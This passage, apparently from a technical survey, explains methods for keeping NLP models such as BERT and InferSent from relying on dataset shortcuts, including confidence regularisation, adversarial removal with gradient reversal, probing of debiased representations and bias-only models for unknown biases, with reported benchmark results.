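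*Mind the Trade-off* attributes the product of experts' in-distribution losses on MNLI largely to these examples. In its experiments, putting the bias-only model back into the ensemble at test time raised MNLI accuracy to the level of plain BERT, but lowered HANS accuracy to plain BERT's poor level.

Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example and lowers only the confidence that the main model should reach on it. It starts from knowledge distillation, a technique in which one network learns to reproduce another's probabilities. A teacher with the same architecture as the main model first learns the task in the ordinary way. For each example, let $t_k$ be the teacher's probability for label $k$ and $\beta = q_y$ the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. The scaled target is

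$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-\beta}},$$

and the main model minimises the cross-entropy with this target in place of the one-hot label:

$$L = -\sum_k s_k \log p_k.$$

The target equals the teacher's prediction when $\beta$ is 0 and approaches a uniform distribution as $\beta$ approaches 1. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.96 and the other two labels 0.02 each. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.90, the target falls to 0.42 for that label and rises to 0.29 for each of the others. If the bias-only model gives the correct label only 0.05, the target for that label is 0.95. The correct label remains the most probable in both cases, so the main model can learn the answer even from a strongly biased example. The targets are computed only once, before the main model is trained, and the method has no strength setting to tune.

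Part of the benefit comes from distillation itself. On HANS, ordinary distillation without the scaling gave about half of the full method's gain. A version that uses the scaled probability of the correct label only as an example weight also gave about half.

The method weakens when nearly all the data are biased. In QQP, word overlap alone is enough to classify almost 80% of the training pairs correctly, and the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of all pairs, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the targets in QQP are therefore close to uniform and provide little information about the right answer. Accuracy on the ordinary QQP test data fell, though less than with the product of experts or learned-mixin.

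### More than one shortcut

A dataset can contain several shortcuts, such as telltale words in the hypothesis and word overlap between the sentences. The product extends naturally. With bias-only probabilities $q^{(1)}, \dots, q^{(m)}$, the combined distribution is

$$e_k \;\propto\; p_k \prod_{i=1}^{m} q_k^{(i)}.$$

Liu and colleagues use this formula, and for reweighting they multiply the separate weights, $\prod_i (1 - q_y^{(i)})$. For the debiased focal loss, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* averages the bias-only predictions and computes a single weight from the average. It avoids training one bias-only model on all the biased features, so that no bias-only model learns relations between them.

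Multiplying several bias-only models together also assumes that the shortcuts are independent of each other given the label. If two bias-only models respond to the same cue, the product counts it twice. For example, two copies of the prediction (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) combine to about (0.003, 0.003, 0.994), and the main model has to compensate for confidence that the data don't justify. The same paper adds a constant that scales the bias-only model's influence in the product. This could offset the double counting, but the constant is another setting to choose, and the paper does so using development data from each target dataset.

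## Can an adversary remove the bias from what the network encodes?

Ensemble methods change what the main model predicts, but they don't directly constrain its internal representation, the lists of numbers that its layers compute from the input. Adversarial methods do, by training the encoder so that a classifier can no longer predict the label from the representation of the biased part of the input. The reasoning is that the main classifier can't use a shortcut that is missing from the representation it receives.

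### Reversing the gradient

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, applied the idea to InferSent, a recurrent network from 2017. InferSent encodes the premise as a vector $v_P$ and the hypothesis as a separate vector $v_H$. Its classifier predicts the label from the two vectors, their difference and their element-by-element product. The team added a second classifier, the adversary, which receives only $v_H$ and therefore acts as a bias-only model. Training then works as follows:

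1. The main classifier predicts the label from both vectors, and the adversary predicts the same label from $v_H$ alone.
2. The adversary's weights move in the direction that lowers its own loss, so it gets better at finding the shortcut.
3. The adversary's gradient changes sign before it reaches the hypothesis encoder, so the encoder's weights move in the direction that raises the adversary's loss. The main loss updates the encoder in the ordinary way at the same time.
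4. After training, the designers discard the adversary.

The sign change happens in a gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015 for adapting classifiers to new sources of data. The layer, written $R$ below, passes $v_H$ on unchanged in the forward direction and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda_{\text{enc}}$ in the backward direction. With $c$ for the main classifier, $a$ for the adversary and $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss, the total loss is

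$$L = \ell\bigl(c(v_P, v_H),\, y\bigr) + \lambda_{\text{loss}}\;\ell\bigl(a(R(v_H)),\, y\bigr).$$

If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the hypothesis encoder, their gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{main}}}{\partial \theta} \;-\; \lambda_{\text{loss}}\,\lambda_{\text{enc}}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta}.$$

Of the two strength parameters, $\lambda_{\text{loss}}$ scales everything that comes from the adversary, including the adversary's own updates, while $\lambda_{\text{enc}}$ scales only the reversed gradient that reaches the encoder.

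A companion paper gives a probabilistic argument for this loss. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, start from a task that no hypothesis-only shortcut can solve, which is to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log P(\text{premise} \mid \text{hyp}, y) = \log P(y \mid \text{premise}, \text{hyp}) + \log P(\text{premise} \mid \text{hyp}) - \log P(y \mid \text{hyp}).$$

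They treat the middle term as a constant. This leaves the ordinary objective minus the log-probability that a hypothesis-only classifier gives to the correct label, which the adversary estimates. The product of experts also uses a hypothesis-only probability, but its bias-only model influences the main model only through the combined prediction, whereas the adversary influences it only through the shared encoder. If the adversary had its own encoder, its term would be constant with respect to the main model's parameters and would not affect the main model's training.

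The team first tried the method on an artificial task. Each premise and hypothesis is a single letter, a or b, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the letters match. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also ends with the letter c. Plain training produced a network that relied only on the c and scored 50% on test pairs without it. With an adversary, test accuracy depended on two strength settings. Whatever the value of the second setting, accuracy was 50% when the first was 1 or lower and 100% when it was 3.5 or higher. An encoder can drop the c here and keep the letter needed to judge entailment. SNLI doesn't allow such a clean separation, because the words that hint at the label also carry meaning.

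### Random premises

The team's other method has no separate adversary. For a fraction $\lambda_{\text{rand}}$ of the training pairs, it replaces the premise with one from another pair and keeps the original label. The new premise has nothing to do with that label, so a correct prediction must come from the hypothesis. The main classifier learns to make this prediction, while a reversed gradient trains the hypothesis encoder to prevent it. The premise encoder receives no update from these pairs. The total loss is

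$$L = (1 - \lambda_{\text{rand}})\,L_{\text{main}} + \lambda_{\text{rand}}\,L_{\text{random}}.$$

The same classifier does both jobs, even though it learns from the shortcut on some pairs and should do without it on others. The companion paper explains this as a precaution, because a separate adversary and the encoder may adapt to each other so that the adversary fails while the shortcut is still in the representation.

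The method is less well justified than the adversary. It assumes that the right label changes when the premise does, but a neutral hypothesis usually stays neutral next to an unrelated premise. In those cases, training penalises the encoder for supporting a correct answer. The derivation also replaces the logarithm of an average over random premises with an average of logarithms. The resulting objective is described as a lower bound on the original, but it is an upper bound because the logarithm is concave, so raising it doesn't guarantee that the original rises.

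### Adversaries for visual question answering

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018) were the first to use an adversary against this kind of shortcut, in visual question answering. In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, they attached a small two-layer classifier to the question vector of an existing network and reversed its gradient, with a single parameter $\lambda_Q$ setting the strength. They noticed that a strong adversary removes so much information that the question vector no longer encodes even that "What color" calls for a colour.

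They therefore added a term that compares two entropies. A good system should be unsure of the answer after reading the question and more certain after seeing the image. Write $H_Q$ for the entropy of the adversary's prediction and $H_{QI}$ for that of the main model's. The question encoder minimises

$$L_{\text{main}} - \lambda_Q L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda_H\,(H_Q - H_{QI}).$$

Only the question encoder learns from the entropy term. Otherwise the main classifier could satisfy it by making sharp predictions regardless of the image.

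Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, tested the adversary on Pythia, a stronger network, without the entropy term. They found that the reversed gradients made training unstable and many runs with high strengths diverged. To stabilize training, they left the adversary's gradient out of the encoder for the first 2,000 updates, then raised it to full strength over the next 4,000.

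The table combines both teams' results. SAN and UpDn are the two networks Ramakrishnan and colleagues used. "Other" covers answers that are not yes, no or a number. The last column gives accuracy after training and testing on the ordinary VQA v2 data.

| Network and training | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, plain | 24.96 | 38.35 | 21.74 | 52.41 |
| SAN, adversary | 27.24 | 54.50 | 16.33 | 52.18 |
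| SAN, adversary and entropy term | 33.29 | 56.65 | 26.02 | 52.31 |
| UpDn, plain | 39.74 | 42.27 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| UpDn, adversary | 40.08 | 42.34 | 46.33 | 60.53 |
| UpDn, adversary and entropy term | 41.17 | 65.49 | 35.48 | 62.75 |
| Pythia, plain | 38.80 | 41.70 | 44.59 | 63.27 |
| Pythia, adversary | 36.33 | 59.33 | 30.41 | 48.78 |
| Pythia, adversary introduced gradually | 42.33 | 59.74 | 40.76 | 51.92 |

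The adversary alone raises the overall score by only 2.3 points for SAN and 0.3 for UpDn, and it lowers Pythia's score unless it is introduced gradually during training. Larger overall gains come mostly from yes/no questions, and for UpDn and Pythia, accuracy on other answers falls. On the older and more biased VQA-CP v1, Pythia's yes/no accuracy rose from 42.58% to 77.64%, while its accuracy on other answers fell from 42.71% to 26.97%.

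The yes/no gains are hard to interpret. In the v1 training data, about 90% of the questions that begin with "Is there a" have the answer "no", and the test set reverses this preference. Pythia's accuracy on these questions rose from 16.75% to 93.41%. Grand and Belinkov take the high yes/no scores as a sign that the network had to some degree learned to answer without the prior. But a network that always answered "yes" to these questions would also do very well.

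Individual errors show what information the question vector lost. The debiased network answered "beach" when asked which animal was in a picture, and it did worse on questions where ordinary knowledge helps, such as the colour of mustard. The two teams report different drops in accuracy on ordinary data. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report losses of less than one point on VQA v2 with both terms, while Grand and Belinkov report that Pythia lost more than 11. Grand and Belinkov could not explain the difference and suspect implementation details. In their own experiments on v1, runs with higher test accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on held-out training data. Both teams chose their settings by test-set score because VQA-CP has no suitable validation set.

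### Why the input needs separate encoders

Ramakrishnan and colleagues call their approach "largely model agnostic", and it works with any network that computes a question vector before using the image. It is still less general than an ensemble method, which needs only the main model's output probabilities, because an adversary needs a place in the network where the biased part of the input is represented by itself.

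BERT has no separate vector for the hypothesis in natural language inference. It receives the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, and from the first layer onwards each word's vector draws on every other word in both sentences. An adversary attached to the hypothesis words would therefore also receive information about the premise. It could use both sentences to predict the label legitimately, and reversing its gradient would train the network to do the task badly. For a similar reason, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, restrict their adversarial experiments to networks with separate sentence vectors and leave networks whose encoders interact to future work.

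A designer could run BERT on the hypothesis alone and attach the adversary there. But this would train BERT to hide the shortcut on inputs it never receives in use, and the shortcut might remain when the premise is present. The adversary also couldn't target word overlap, which depends on both sentences.

The strength settings don't transfer well between networks either. The best $\lambda_Q$ was 0.15 for SAN and 0.005 for UpDn, a thirtyfold difference.

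### Results on SNLI

In experiments by Belinkov and colleagues, adding an adversary lowered InferSent's accuracy on SNLI-hard, the part of the test set where a hypothesis-only classifier fails. Accuracy there should rise if the adversary removes the hypothesis-only shortcut. InferSent alone scored 84.22% on the ordinary SNLI test set and 68.02% on SNLI-hard. It scored 83.56% and 66.27% with the adversary, and 78.30% and 55.60% with random premises.

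The choice of settings may partly explain why the adversary had a small effect. The team kept the configuration that scored best on ordinary validation data, where the shortcut helps, and this favours weak debiasing. This way of choosing settings can't explain the large loss with random premises. That loss may have occurred because SNLI-hard still contains shortcuts, which the method also removed, or because the hypothesis vector lost information in general.

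To decide between them, the team examined ten words that mark contradictions in SNLI, such as "sleeping" and "nobody". With 40% random premises, the network's tendency to answer "contradiction" when one of these words appeared dropped by 43% to 88%, depending on the word. They conclude that the loss was concentrated on the shortcuts. But the result depends heavily on the settings. With random premises throughout, the tendency increased for seven of the ten words, although that setting gives the ordinary training loss a weight of zero and so hardly trains the network to do the task. The separate adversary had no consistent effect on the ten words.

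Results on other datasets are more favourable. The companion paper trained models on SNLI and tested them on 12 other datasets, including SNLI-hard, and the adversary improved accuracy on nine. Eight of these gains were 2 points or less, and the ninth was 6.5. Random premises improved accuracy on only five of the 12, but the largest gain was 31 points, on SICK, where accuracy rose from 25.64% to 56.75%. Tsuchiya found that always guessing SICK's most common label gives 56.7% accuracy, so the network may simply have learned to give that label more often.

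*HypoNLI* built a harder test from phrases in the hypothesis that strongly predict one label, such as "at home" for contradiction. Every such phrase predicts a wrong label in the hard set and the right label in the easy set. The experiments again used InferSent.

| Training on SNLI | Full test set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| Example weights only | 84.1 | 95.5 | 61.7 |
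| Adversary | 81.6 | 92.5 | 59.9 |
| Adversary and weights | 82.2 | 86.9 | 63.3 |
| Adversary and adjustable weights | 80.9 | 78.2 | 67.3 |

The weights depend on whether an example contains a telltale phrase from the list. In the main classifier's loss, examples without one count five times as much as examples with one, and in the adversary's loss the ratio is reversed. The adjustable version raises the weights during training whenever the gap in accuracy between easy and hard development examples exceeds 15 points.

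The adversary alone gained one point on the hard set and lost three on the full test. Reweighting alone did better on both, so it probably accounts for much of the combined methods' benefit. The adjustable weights reduced the accuracy gap between the easy and hard sets by 27 points, from 38 to 11, but 19 of those points came from lower accuracy on the easy set.

### What a new classifier finds

A failing adversary doesn't prove that the representation is free of the shortcut. Belinkov and colleagues tested this by freezing the hypothesis encoder after adversarial training and fitting a new classifier to predict the label from its vectors. The original adversary performed poorly, but the new classifier came close to the accuracy of a hypothesis-only model trained from scratch, which is about 69% on SNLI. The encoder had learned to defeat one adversary while keeping nearly all the information.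 Encoders trained with random premises did contain less of it at high strengths, but accuracy on the task also fell.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had found the same pattern when they tried to remove an author's race, gender or age from the representation of a tweet. They call an attribute "leaked" if a newly trained classifier can predict it better than chance, and "guarded" if none can. In one experiment, the network predicted the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, with chance at 50%. The adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, but a new classifier with the same architecture and training data reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in adversarial training. Without an adversary, a new classifier reached 64.5%, so the method had removed only part of the information. For gender it removed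 little, lowering accuracy from 60.1% to 58.5%.

Belinkov and colleagues suspect that the remaining bias comes from the word embeddings, the pretrained vectors that represent each input word. InferSent keeps these fixed, so the adversary could change only how the encoder combines them. The team trained a classifier on the output of a hypothesis encoder with random weights, and it reached 63.26% accuracy, compared with 34.28% for always guessing the most common label. Much of the bias therefore passes through almost any encoder, and the team suggests extending adversarial training to the embeddings. This explains where the new classifier's information comes from, but not why the encoder failed to discard it. An encoder can discard such information even with the same fixed embeddings, since the new classifier did worse after strong random-premise training than it did on the random encoder.

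Another explanation is that the reversed gradient trains the encoder to raise the current adversary's loss, which it can do without removing the information the adversary uses. Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody" and its label is contradiction. An adversary that gives this label a probability of 0.90 has a loss of 0.11. If the encoder erased the word from the vector, the adversary could only guess, and its loss would be about 1.10. But if the encoder changed the vector so that the adversary gave contradiction a probability of 0.05, the loss would be 3.0. The encoder can therefore raise the loss more by changing how the information is encoded than by deleting it. The adversary then adapts, the encoder changes the encoding again, and a new classifier trained on the final vectors can still learn to recover the information.

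Bias is harder to remove in natural language inference than in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments because a hypothesis-only adversary predicts the task label itself. They balanced their data so that race, for instance, was uncorrelated with sentiment, and an encoder could in principle discard race and keep sentiment. In inference, if a hypothesis states that nobody is present, the main classifier needs this information to compare the hypothesis with the premise, but the adversary penalises the encoder for representing it.

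### Several adversaries at once

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, argue that one adversary is too few for a long sentence vector. InferSent's has 2,048 numbers, which leaves many ways to encode the same information. They trained up to 20 adversaries at once, each with its own random starting weights. The encoder and the main classifier minimise

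$$(1 - \lambda)\,L_{\text{main}} - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{adv}}^{(i)},$$

where $n$ is the number of adversaries. A change to the encoder that fools one adversary but helps the others brings little benefit, so disguises should become harder to find.

Their check was also stricter than the previous one. They froze the encoder, fitted 20 new hypothesis-only classifiers from different random starts, and reported the highest of the 20 accuracies. Each cell of the table gives this accuracy in per cent, so lower values mean less of the shortcut was left.

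| Adversaries in training | Vector length 256 | Length 512 | Length 1,024 | Length 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| One | 44 | 52 | 58 | 62 |
| Five | 42 | 45 | 53 | 58 |
| Ten | 43 | 44 | 52 | 57 |
| Twenty | 44 | 44 | 52 | 53 |

At InferSent's full length, one adversary lowered the figure by only 4 points, which agrees with the earlier finding, while 20 lowered it by 13. The team repeated the comparison between one and five adversaries with ten random seeds. The difference was statistically significant at every length except 256, where one adversary already did nearly as well as five. A single adversary could also remove more of the bias when the team raised $\lambda$ to 0.9 or above, but the main classifier's accuracy then dropped sharply, which did not happen with 20 adversaries.

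Even the best of these results is well above the 34% accuracy from always guessing the most common label, and the bias looks more thoroughly removed when the classifier checking for it is linear. The adversaries and the new classifiers in the table are all linear, meaning that they add up weighted inputs with no intermediate layer. With ten linear adversaries on the full-length vectors, a deeper, non-linear classifier reached 66%, against 56% for a linear one. With five adversaries at length 512, the figures were 66% and 44%. Non-linear adversaries didn't solve the problem, since a non-linear classifier still reached 62% at full length and 60% at length 512.

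Stacey and colleagues argue that this is enough when the main classifier is the same kind as the checking classifier, because a classifier that can't relearn the shortcut can't use it. The argument is sound, but it requires the checking classifier's performance to drop to chance, and theirs never did.

Models with more of the shortcut removed were somewhat more accurate on other test sets. On SNLI-hard, one adversary gained 1.1 points over plain training, which could be chance (p = 0.07), and 20 adversaries gained 1.6 (p = 0.015). Across 13 test sets, including the ordinary SNLI test, the average gain was 2.5 points with several adversaries, 1.6 with one and 1.2 with the product of experts from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. Most of the lead comes from two sets, where several adversaries gained 12 and 13.5 points. Without those two, several adversaries gain 0.6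 points on average and the product gains 0.5. The product gained more on SNLI-hard, 4.2 points compared with 1.7 for several adversaries, but it lost 3.9 points on the ordinary SNLI test, where several adversaries gained 0.8.

### Probing models trained with an ensemble

Ensemble methods don't constrain the representation, so they might leave the shortcut there or even strengthen it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined this with probes, small classifiers trained on a frozen representation to find out what it contains. They trained BERT on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER with the product of experts, the debiased focal loss and confidence regularisation, then fitted linear probes to BERT's vector for the whole input.

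These probes predict the biased feature rather than the label. One detects whether the hypothesis or claim contains any of 27 negative words. Another detects whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. A third detects whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. The team balanced each probing dataset so that half the examples had the feature.

Accuracy alone is a crude measure, because a probe with enough data can reach high accuracy on a feature that is hard to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the answers to someone who already has the representations. The sender transmits the answers in blocks and retrains the probe after each block on everything sent so far. An answer to which the probe gives the probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. The fewer examples a probe needs in order to become accurate,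 the shorter the total message. The final measure is the compression,

$$C = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}},$$

where $L_{\text{online}}$ is the length of this message and $L_{\text{uniform}}$ is its length without any probe, which is one bit per answer here. A compression of 4 means that an answer costs a quarter of a bit on average.

The table shows some of the MNLI results. The accuracy columns are for the non-entailed HANS pairs with the same kind of overlap.

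| BERT model | Overlap: compression | HANS accuracy | Unbroken stretch: compression | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Plain training on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
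| Debiased focal loss, small BERT as bias-only model | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

Plain training on MNLI made word overlap much easier to extract than it was after pretraining, and every debiasing method on MNLI made it easier still. When the team strengthened the debiasing within one method, by raising the exponent $\gamma$ of the debiased focal loss from 1 to 4, compression rose too. They also probed the MNLI models for nine general properties of sentences, such as the tense of the main verb, and found little difference between debiased and plain models. The increase in extractability therefore seems specific to the biased features.

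The evidence is weaker for the claim that more robust models encode more of the bias. Across the debiased models, the correlation between the gain out of distribution and the gain in compression was positive in six of seven combinations of dataset and feature, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was −0.26, for negative words on MNLI. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the 5% level by itself. On SNLI, two debiased models had lower compression for word overlap than the plain model but did better on HANS. On FEVER, compression differed only slightly, at 2.97 for the plain model and 3.00 to 3.31 for the debiased ones. The team also measured robustness to overlap only on the non-entailed half of HANS, where a general preference for "non-entailment" raises the score.

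### Does encoding a bias mean using it?

If a representation contains no information about a feature, a classifier that receives only that representation cannot depend on the feature. But a classifier may also ignore a feature that its representation does contain. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers, one recording whether the hypothesis contains a negative word and the other recording whether it contradicts the premise. A probe can read the first number perfectly even if the classifier's final layer gives it a weight of zero and so doesn't use it.

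Mendelson and Belinkov found that, after debiasing, word overlap was easier to extract from BERT even though BERT's predictions depended on it less, at least as measured by HANS. With negative words on MNLI, some models encoded the words more clearly without becoming more accurate on the hard test examples. Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that success on such a test is poor evidence of an unbiased representation. They add that the extra information isn't necessarily harmful, because a network needs to represent negation to handle it correctly.

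The mathematics of the product of experts suggests why debiasing might strengthen a biased feature. In Clark and colleagues' Dependent experiment, the main model could correct the bias-only model's errors only by detecting when the shortcut was present. Giving extra weight to bias-conflicting examples has a similar effect. To classify the pair "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" correctly, a network must in some form encode that the words are the same but their order differs. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this explanation directly.

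The frozen-encoder test has the same limitation. A new classifier reaches nearly 69% from the hypothesis vector, which shows that the shortcut is available to the main classifier, but not that the main classifier relies on it. A new classifier reaches 63% even with a random encoder, which has learned no shortcut. The adversary's own low accuracy isn't good evidence of removal either. Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw a sign of success in their question-only classifier's accuracy of 13.85% on the training questions after adversarial training, compared with 24.84% for one trained on the plain network's question vectors. But the 13.85% comes from the adversary that the encoder had learned to defeat, and they report no result for a new classifier.

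To test directly whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to intervene on that feature. They can change it in the input while keeping the correct label the same, or erase it from the frozen representation, and then see whether the predictions change. If a network encodes both the shortcut and the relevant evidence, it may not need a new encoder. Later methods that retrain only the last layer build on this possibility.

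## Where does the bias-only model come from when the bias is unknown?

All the methods described so far start from a known shortcut. Designers build the bias-only model around it, for example by hiding the premise or supplying only overlap features. *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also restricts the training data. It trains each bias-only model only on examples that contain the feature in question, such as MNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so that the model learns as little as possible about other shortcuts.

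Designers have to describe the bias again for every new dataset, and a shortcut that nobody suspects stays in place. From 2020 on, several teams therefore looked for bias-only models that need no such description. These models usually receive the whole input, but a small training sample, a small network or a special loss function limits what they learn. The designers assume that a model limited in this way learns mostly shortcuts.

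### A small training sample

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, start from the observation that neural networks tend to fit simple surface patterns first. To test this on BERT, they put a number code in front of the hypothesis in 30% of the MNLI training pairs. The code matched the label in 60% to 90% of these pairs, depending on the version of the training set. Early in training, accuracy rose to about 100% on test pairs where the code was right and fell to almost 0% on test pairs where it was wrong. The effect was clearest when the code was most reliable.

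An early checkpoint of BERT could therefore serve as a bias-only model, but its predictions are too uncertain. After one pass over 5,000 examples, BERT followed the code (93% accuracy where the code was right, 5% where it was wrong), yet most of its highest probabilities were near 0.4, close to the 0.33 of a uniform guess. Multiplying the main model's probabilities by nearly uniform ones hardly changes its training. Three passes over 2,000 examples gave similar accuracies (98% and 8%) but much higher confidence.

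The resulting method, self-debiasing, trains a copy of the main model for a few passes on a small random sample (2,000 examples for MNLI and 500 for QQP). It then freezes the copy and uses its probabilities on the remaining training data in any of the ensemble losses. The team chose the sample size and number of passes without using the out-of-distribution tests, looking for a model that labels 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples correctly and gives more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9.

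The table compares this model with hand-built overlap features, using accuracy for MNLI and HANS and F1 for QQP and PAWS. F1 combines the share of a label's predictions that are correct with the share of that label's true cases that the model finds.

| Training of BERT | MNLI | HANS | QQP, duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.5 | 61.5 | 87.9 | 48.7 | 17.6 |
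| Reweighting, overlap features | 83.5 | 69.2 | 85.5 | 49.7 | 51.2 |
| Reweighting, small sample | 81.4 | 68.6 | 75.7 | 43.7 | 69.9 |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 82.9 | 67.9 | 84.3 | 50.3 | 61.2 |
| Product of experts, small sample | 80.7 | 68.5 | 77.4 | 44.1 | 69.4 |

On HANS, debiasing with the small-sample model works about as well as with the hand-built one, even though the small-sample model wasn't designed around word overlap. It lowers performance more on ordinary data, especially on QQP duplicates, where reweighting loses 12 points, compared with 2 for the hand-built model. On PAWS, it gains more on non-duplicates but loses on duplicates, so part of the gain may come from a general tendency to answer "not a duplicate".

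To reduce the cost, Utama and colleagues weaken the bias-only model gradually during training. They raise its probabilities to a power $\alpha$ and rescale them:

$$q'_k = \frac{q_k^{\alpha}}{\sum_j q_j^{\alpha}}.$$

The power falls from 1 at the start of training to 0.8 at the end. With the product of experts, this recovered 1.2 points on MNLI and lost 1.7 on HANS. Lowering the power to 0 makes the last steps equivalent to plain training. This returned the PAWS scores to those of plain BERT, so a network can evidently still learn a shortcut late in training.

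### A small network

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2021) limit the size of the network instead of the size of the sample. Their bias-only model is BERT-tiny, which has two layers and about 4 million weights, while the main model has 110 million. They assume such a small network can't represent the more complex features the task requires.

Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, compared BERT-tiny and the small-sample model as bias-only models in their own code. With standard debiasing, HANS accuracy was 67.8% using BERT-tiny and 67.1% using the small-sample model, compared with 62.0% for plain BERT. On QQP, training with the small-sample model did not give adequate results, although Utama and colleagues had reported large gains on PAWS with it.

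In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), Clark and colleagues apply the same idea by training a low-capacity model and a high-capacity model together as an ensemble. They expect the low-capacity model to learn the simple patterns, and they discard it after training. Joint training removes the need for a separate first stage. However, the high-capacity model can learn the simple patterns too, so a low ensemble loss doesn't prove that those patterns are confined to the low-capacity model.

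### Easy examples and early errors

*Learning from Failure* (2020), by Nam, Cha and colleagues, uses a full-sized bias-only network and changes its loss. The generalised cross-entropy, which other researchers had developed for training with wrong labels, is

$$L = \frac{1 - q_y^{\tau}}{\tau},$$

where $q_y$ is again the bias-only model's probability for the correct label and $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $q_y^{\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.7$, an example that the network already labels correctly with a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, and one with a probability of 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network therefore goes on learning what it already finds easy and largely ignores the exceptions. The main model trains at the same time and gives more weight to examples on which the bias-only network's loss is high relative to its own.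 The method assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task.

*Just Train Twice* (2021), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, trains an ordinary classifier briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second classifier with extra weight on them. The first classifier serves as the bias-only model, but the method uses only its errors, not its probabilities. This assumes that the errors are mainly bias-conflicting examples. *Just Train Twice* also used validation data with group labels to tune settings such as the length of the first stage and the amount of extra weight, so the bias was not entirely unknown.

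### One expert for each label

A softmax forces the probabilities of all labels to sum to 1, so a bias-only model can become confident in one label only because the others look unlikely. For example, a neutral pair with little word overlap and no negation lacks the usual signs of entailment and contradiction. The model may therefore confidently predict "neutral" although the pair contains no shortcut for that label, and the ensemble would then treat it as a biased example. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training one binary classifier per label, for instance contradiction against everything else.

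They first train an ordinary BERT-tiny on all the labels and use its probability $q_y$ for the correct label to weight the experts' training data. For the expert on a given label, an example with that label has weight $q_y^{\alpha}$, and an example with any other label has weight $(1-q_y)^{\alpha}$. This weighting focuses the expert on examples that show its own label's shortcut and makes it less likely to learn the shortcuts of the other labels. The effect is mild at $\alpha = 0.2$, the value for MNLI, where an example of the expert's own label has weight 0.98 if $q_y$ is 0.9 and 0.63 if $q_y$ is 0.1. A final softmax turns the experts' outputs into one distribution for the product of experts.

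With both changes, accuracy was 72.6% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI. With three ordinary BERT-tiny models in place of the experts, it was 67.9% on HANS and 83.1% on MNLI. The separate classifiers can't add much on QQP because it has only two labels.

The experts became more effective with longer training, as HANS accuracy rose from 68.0% after 2,000 updates to the experts to 71.0% after 10,000 and 72.6% after three full passes through the data. This fits poorly with the idea that a model is most biased early in training. BERT-tiny's size probably still limits it however long it trains, while its predictions become more confident.

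### Does the bias-only model have to be weaker?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing*, question whether the bias-only model needs to be weak at all. Their method, READ, builds on work by Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), who put a small classifier on the lower layers of the main model and trained both together. READ adds an ensemble inside the network. Each layer of BERT updates a word's vector with a weighted average over all the words, and the weights are called attention. In the layers that the two models share, READ gives each model its own attention and combines them during training:

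$$a_e = (1-\alpha)\,a_m + \alpha\,a_b.$$

Here $a_m$ is the main model's attention, $a_b$ is the bias-only model's, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The product of experts combines the two models' final probabilities as before. Gradients from the ensemble loss don't reach $a_b$, and at test time the main model uses $a_m$ alone. The team adds the attention weights because multiplying them made training unstable.

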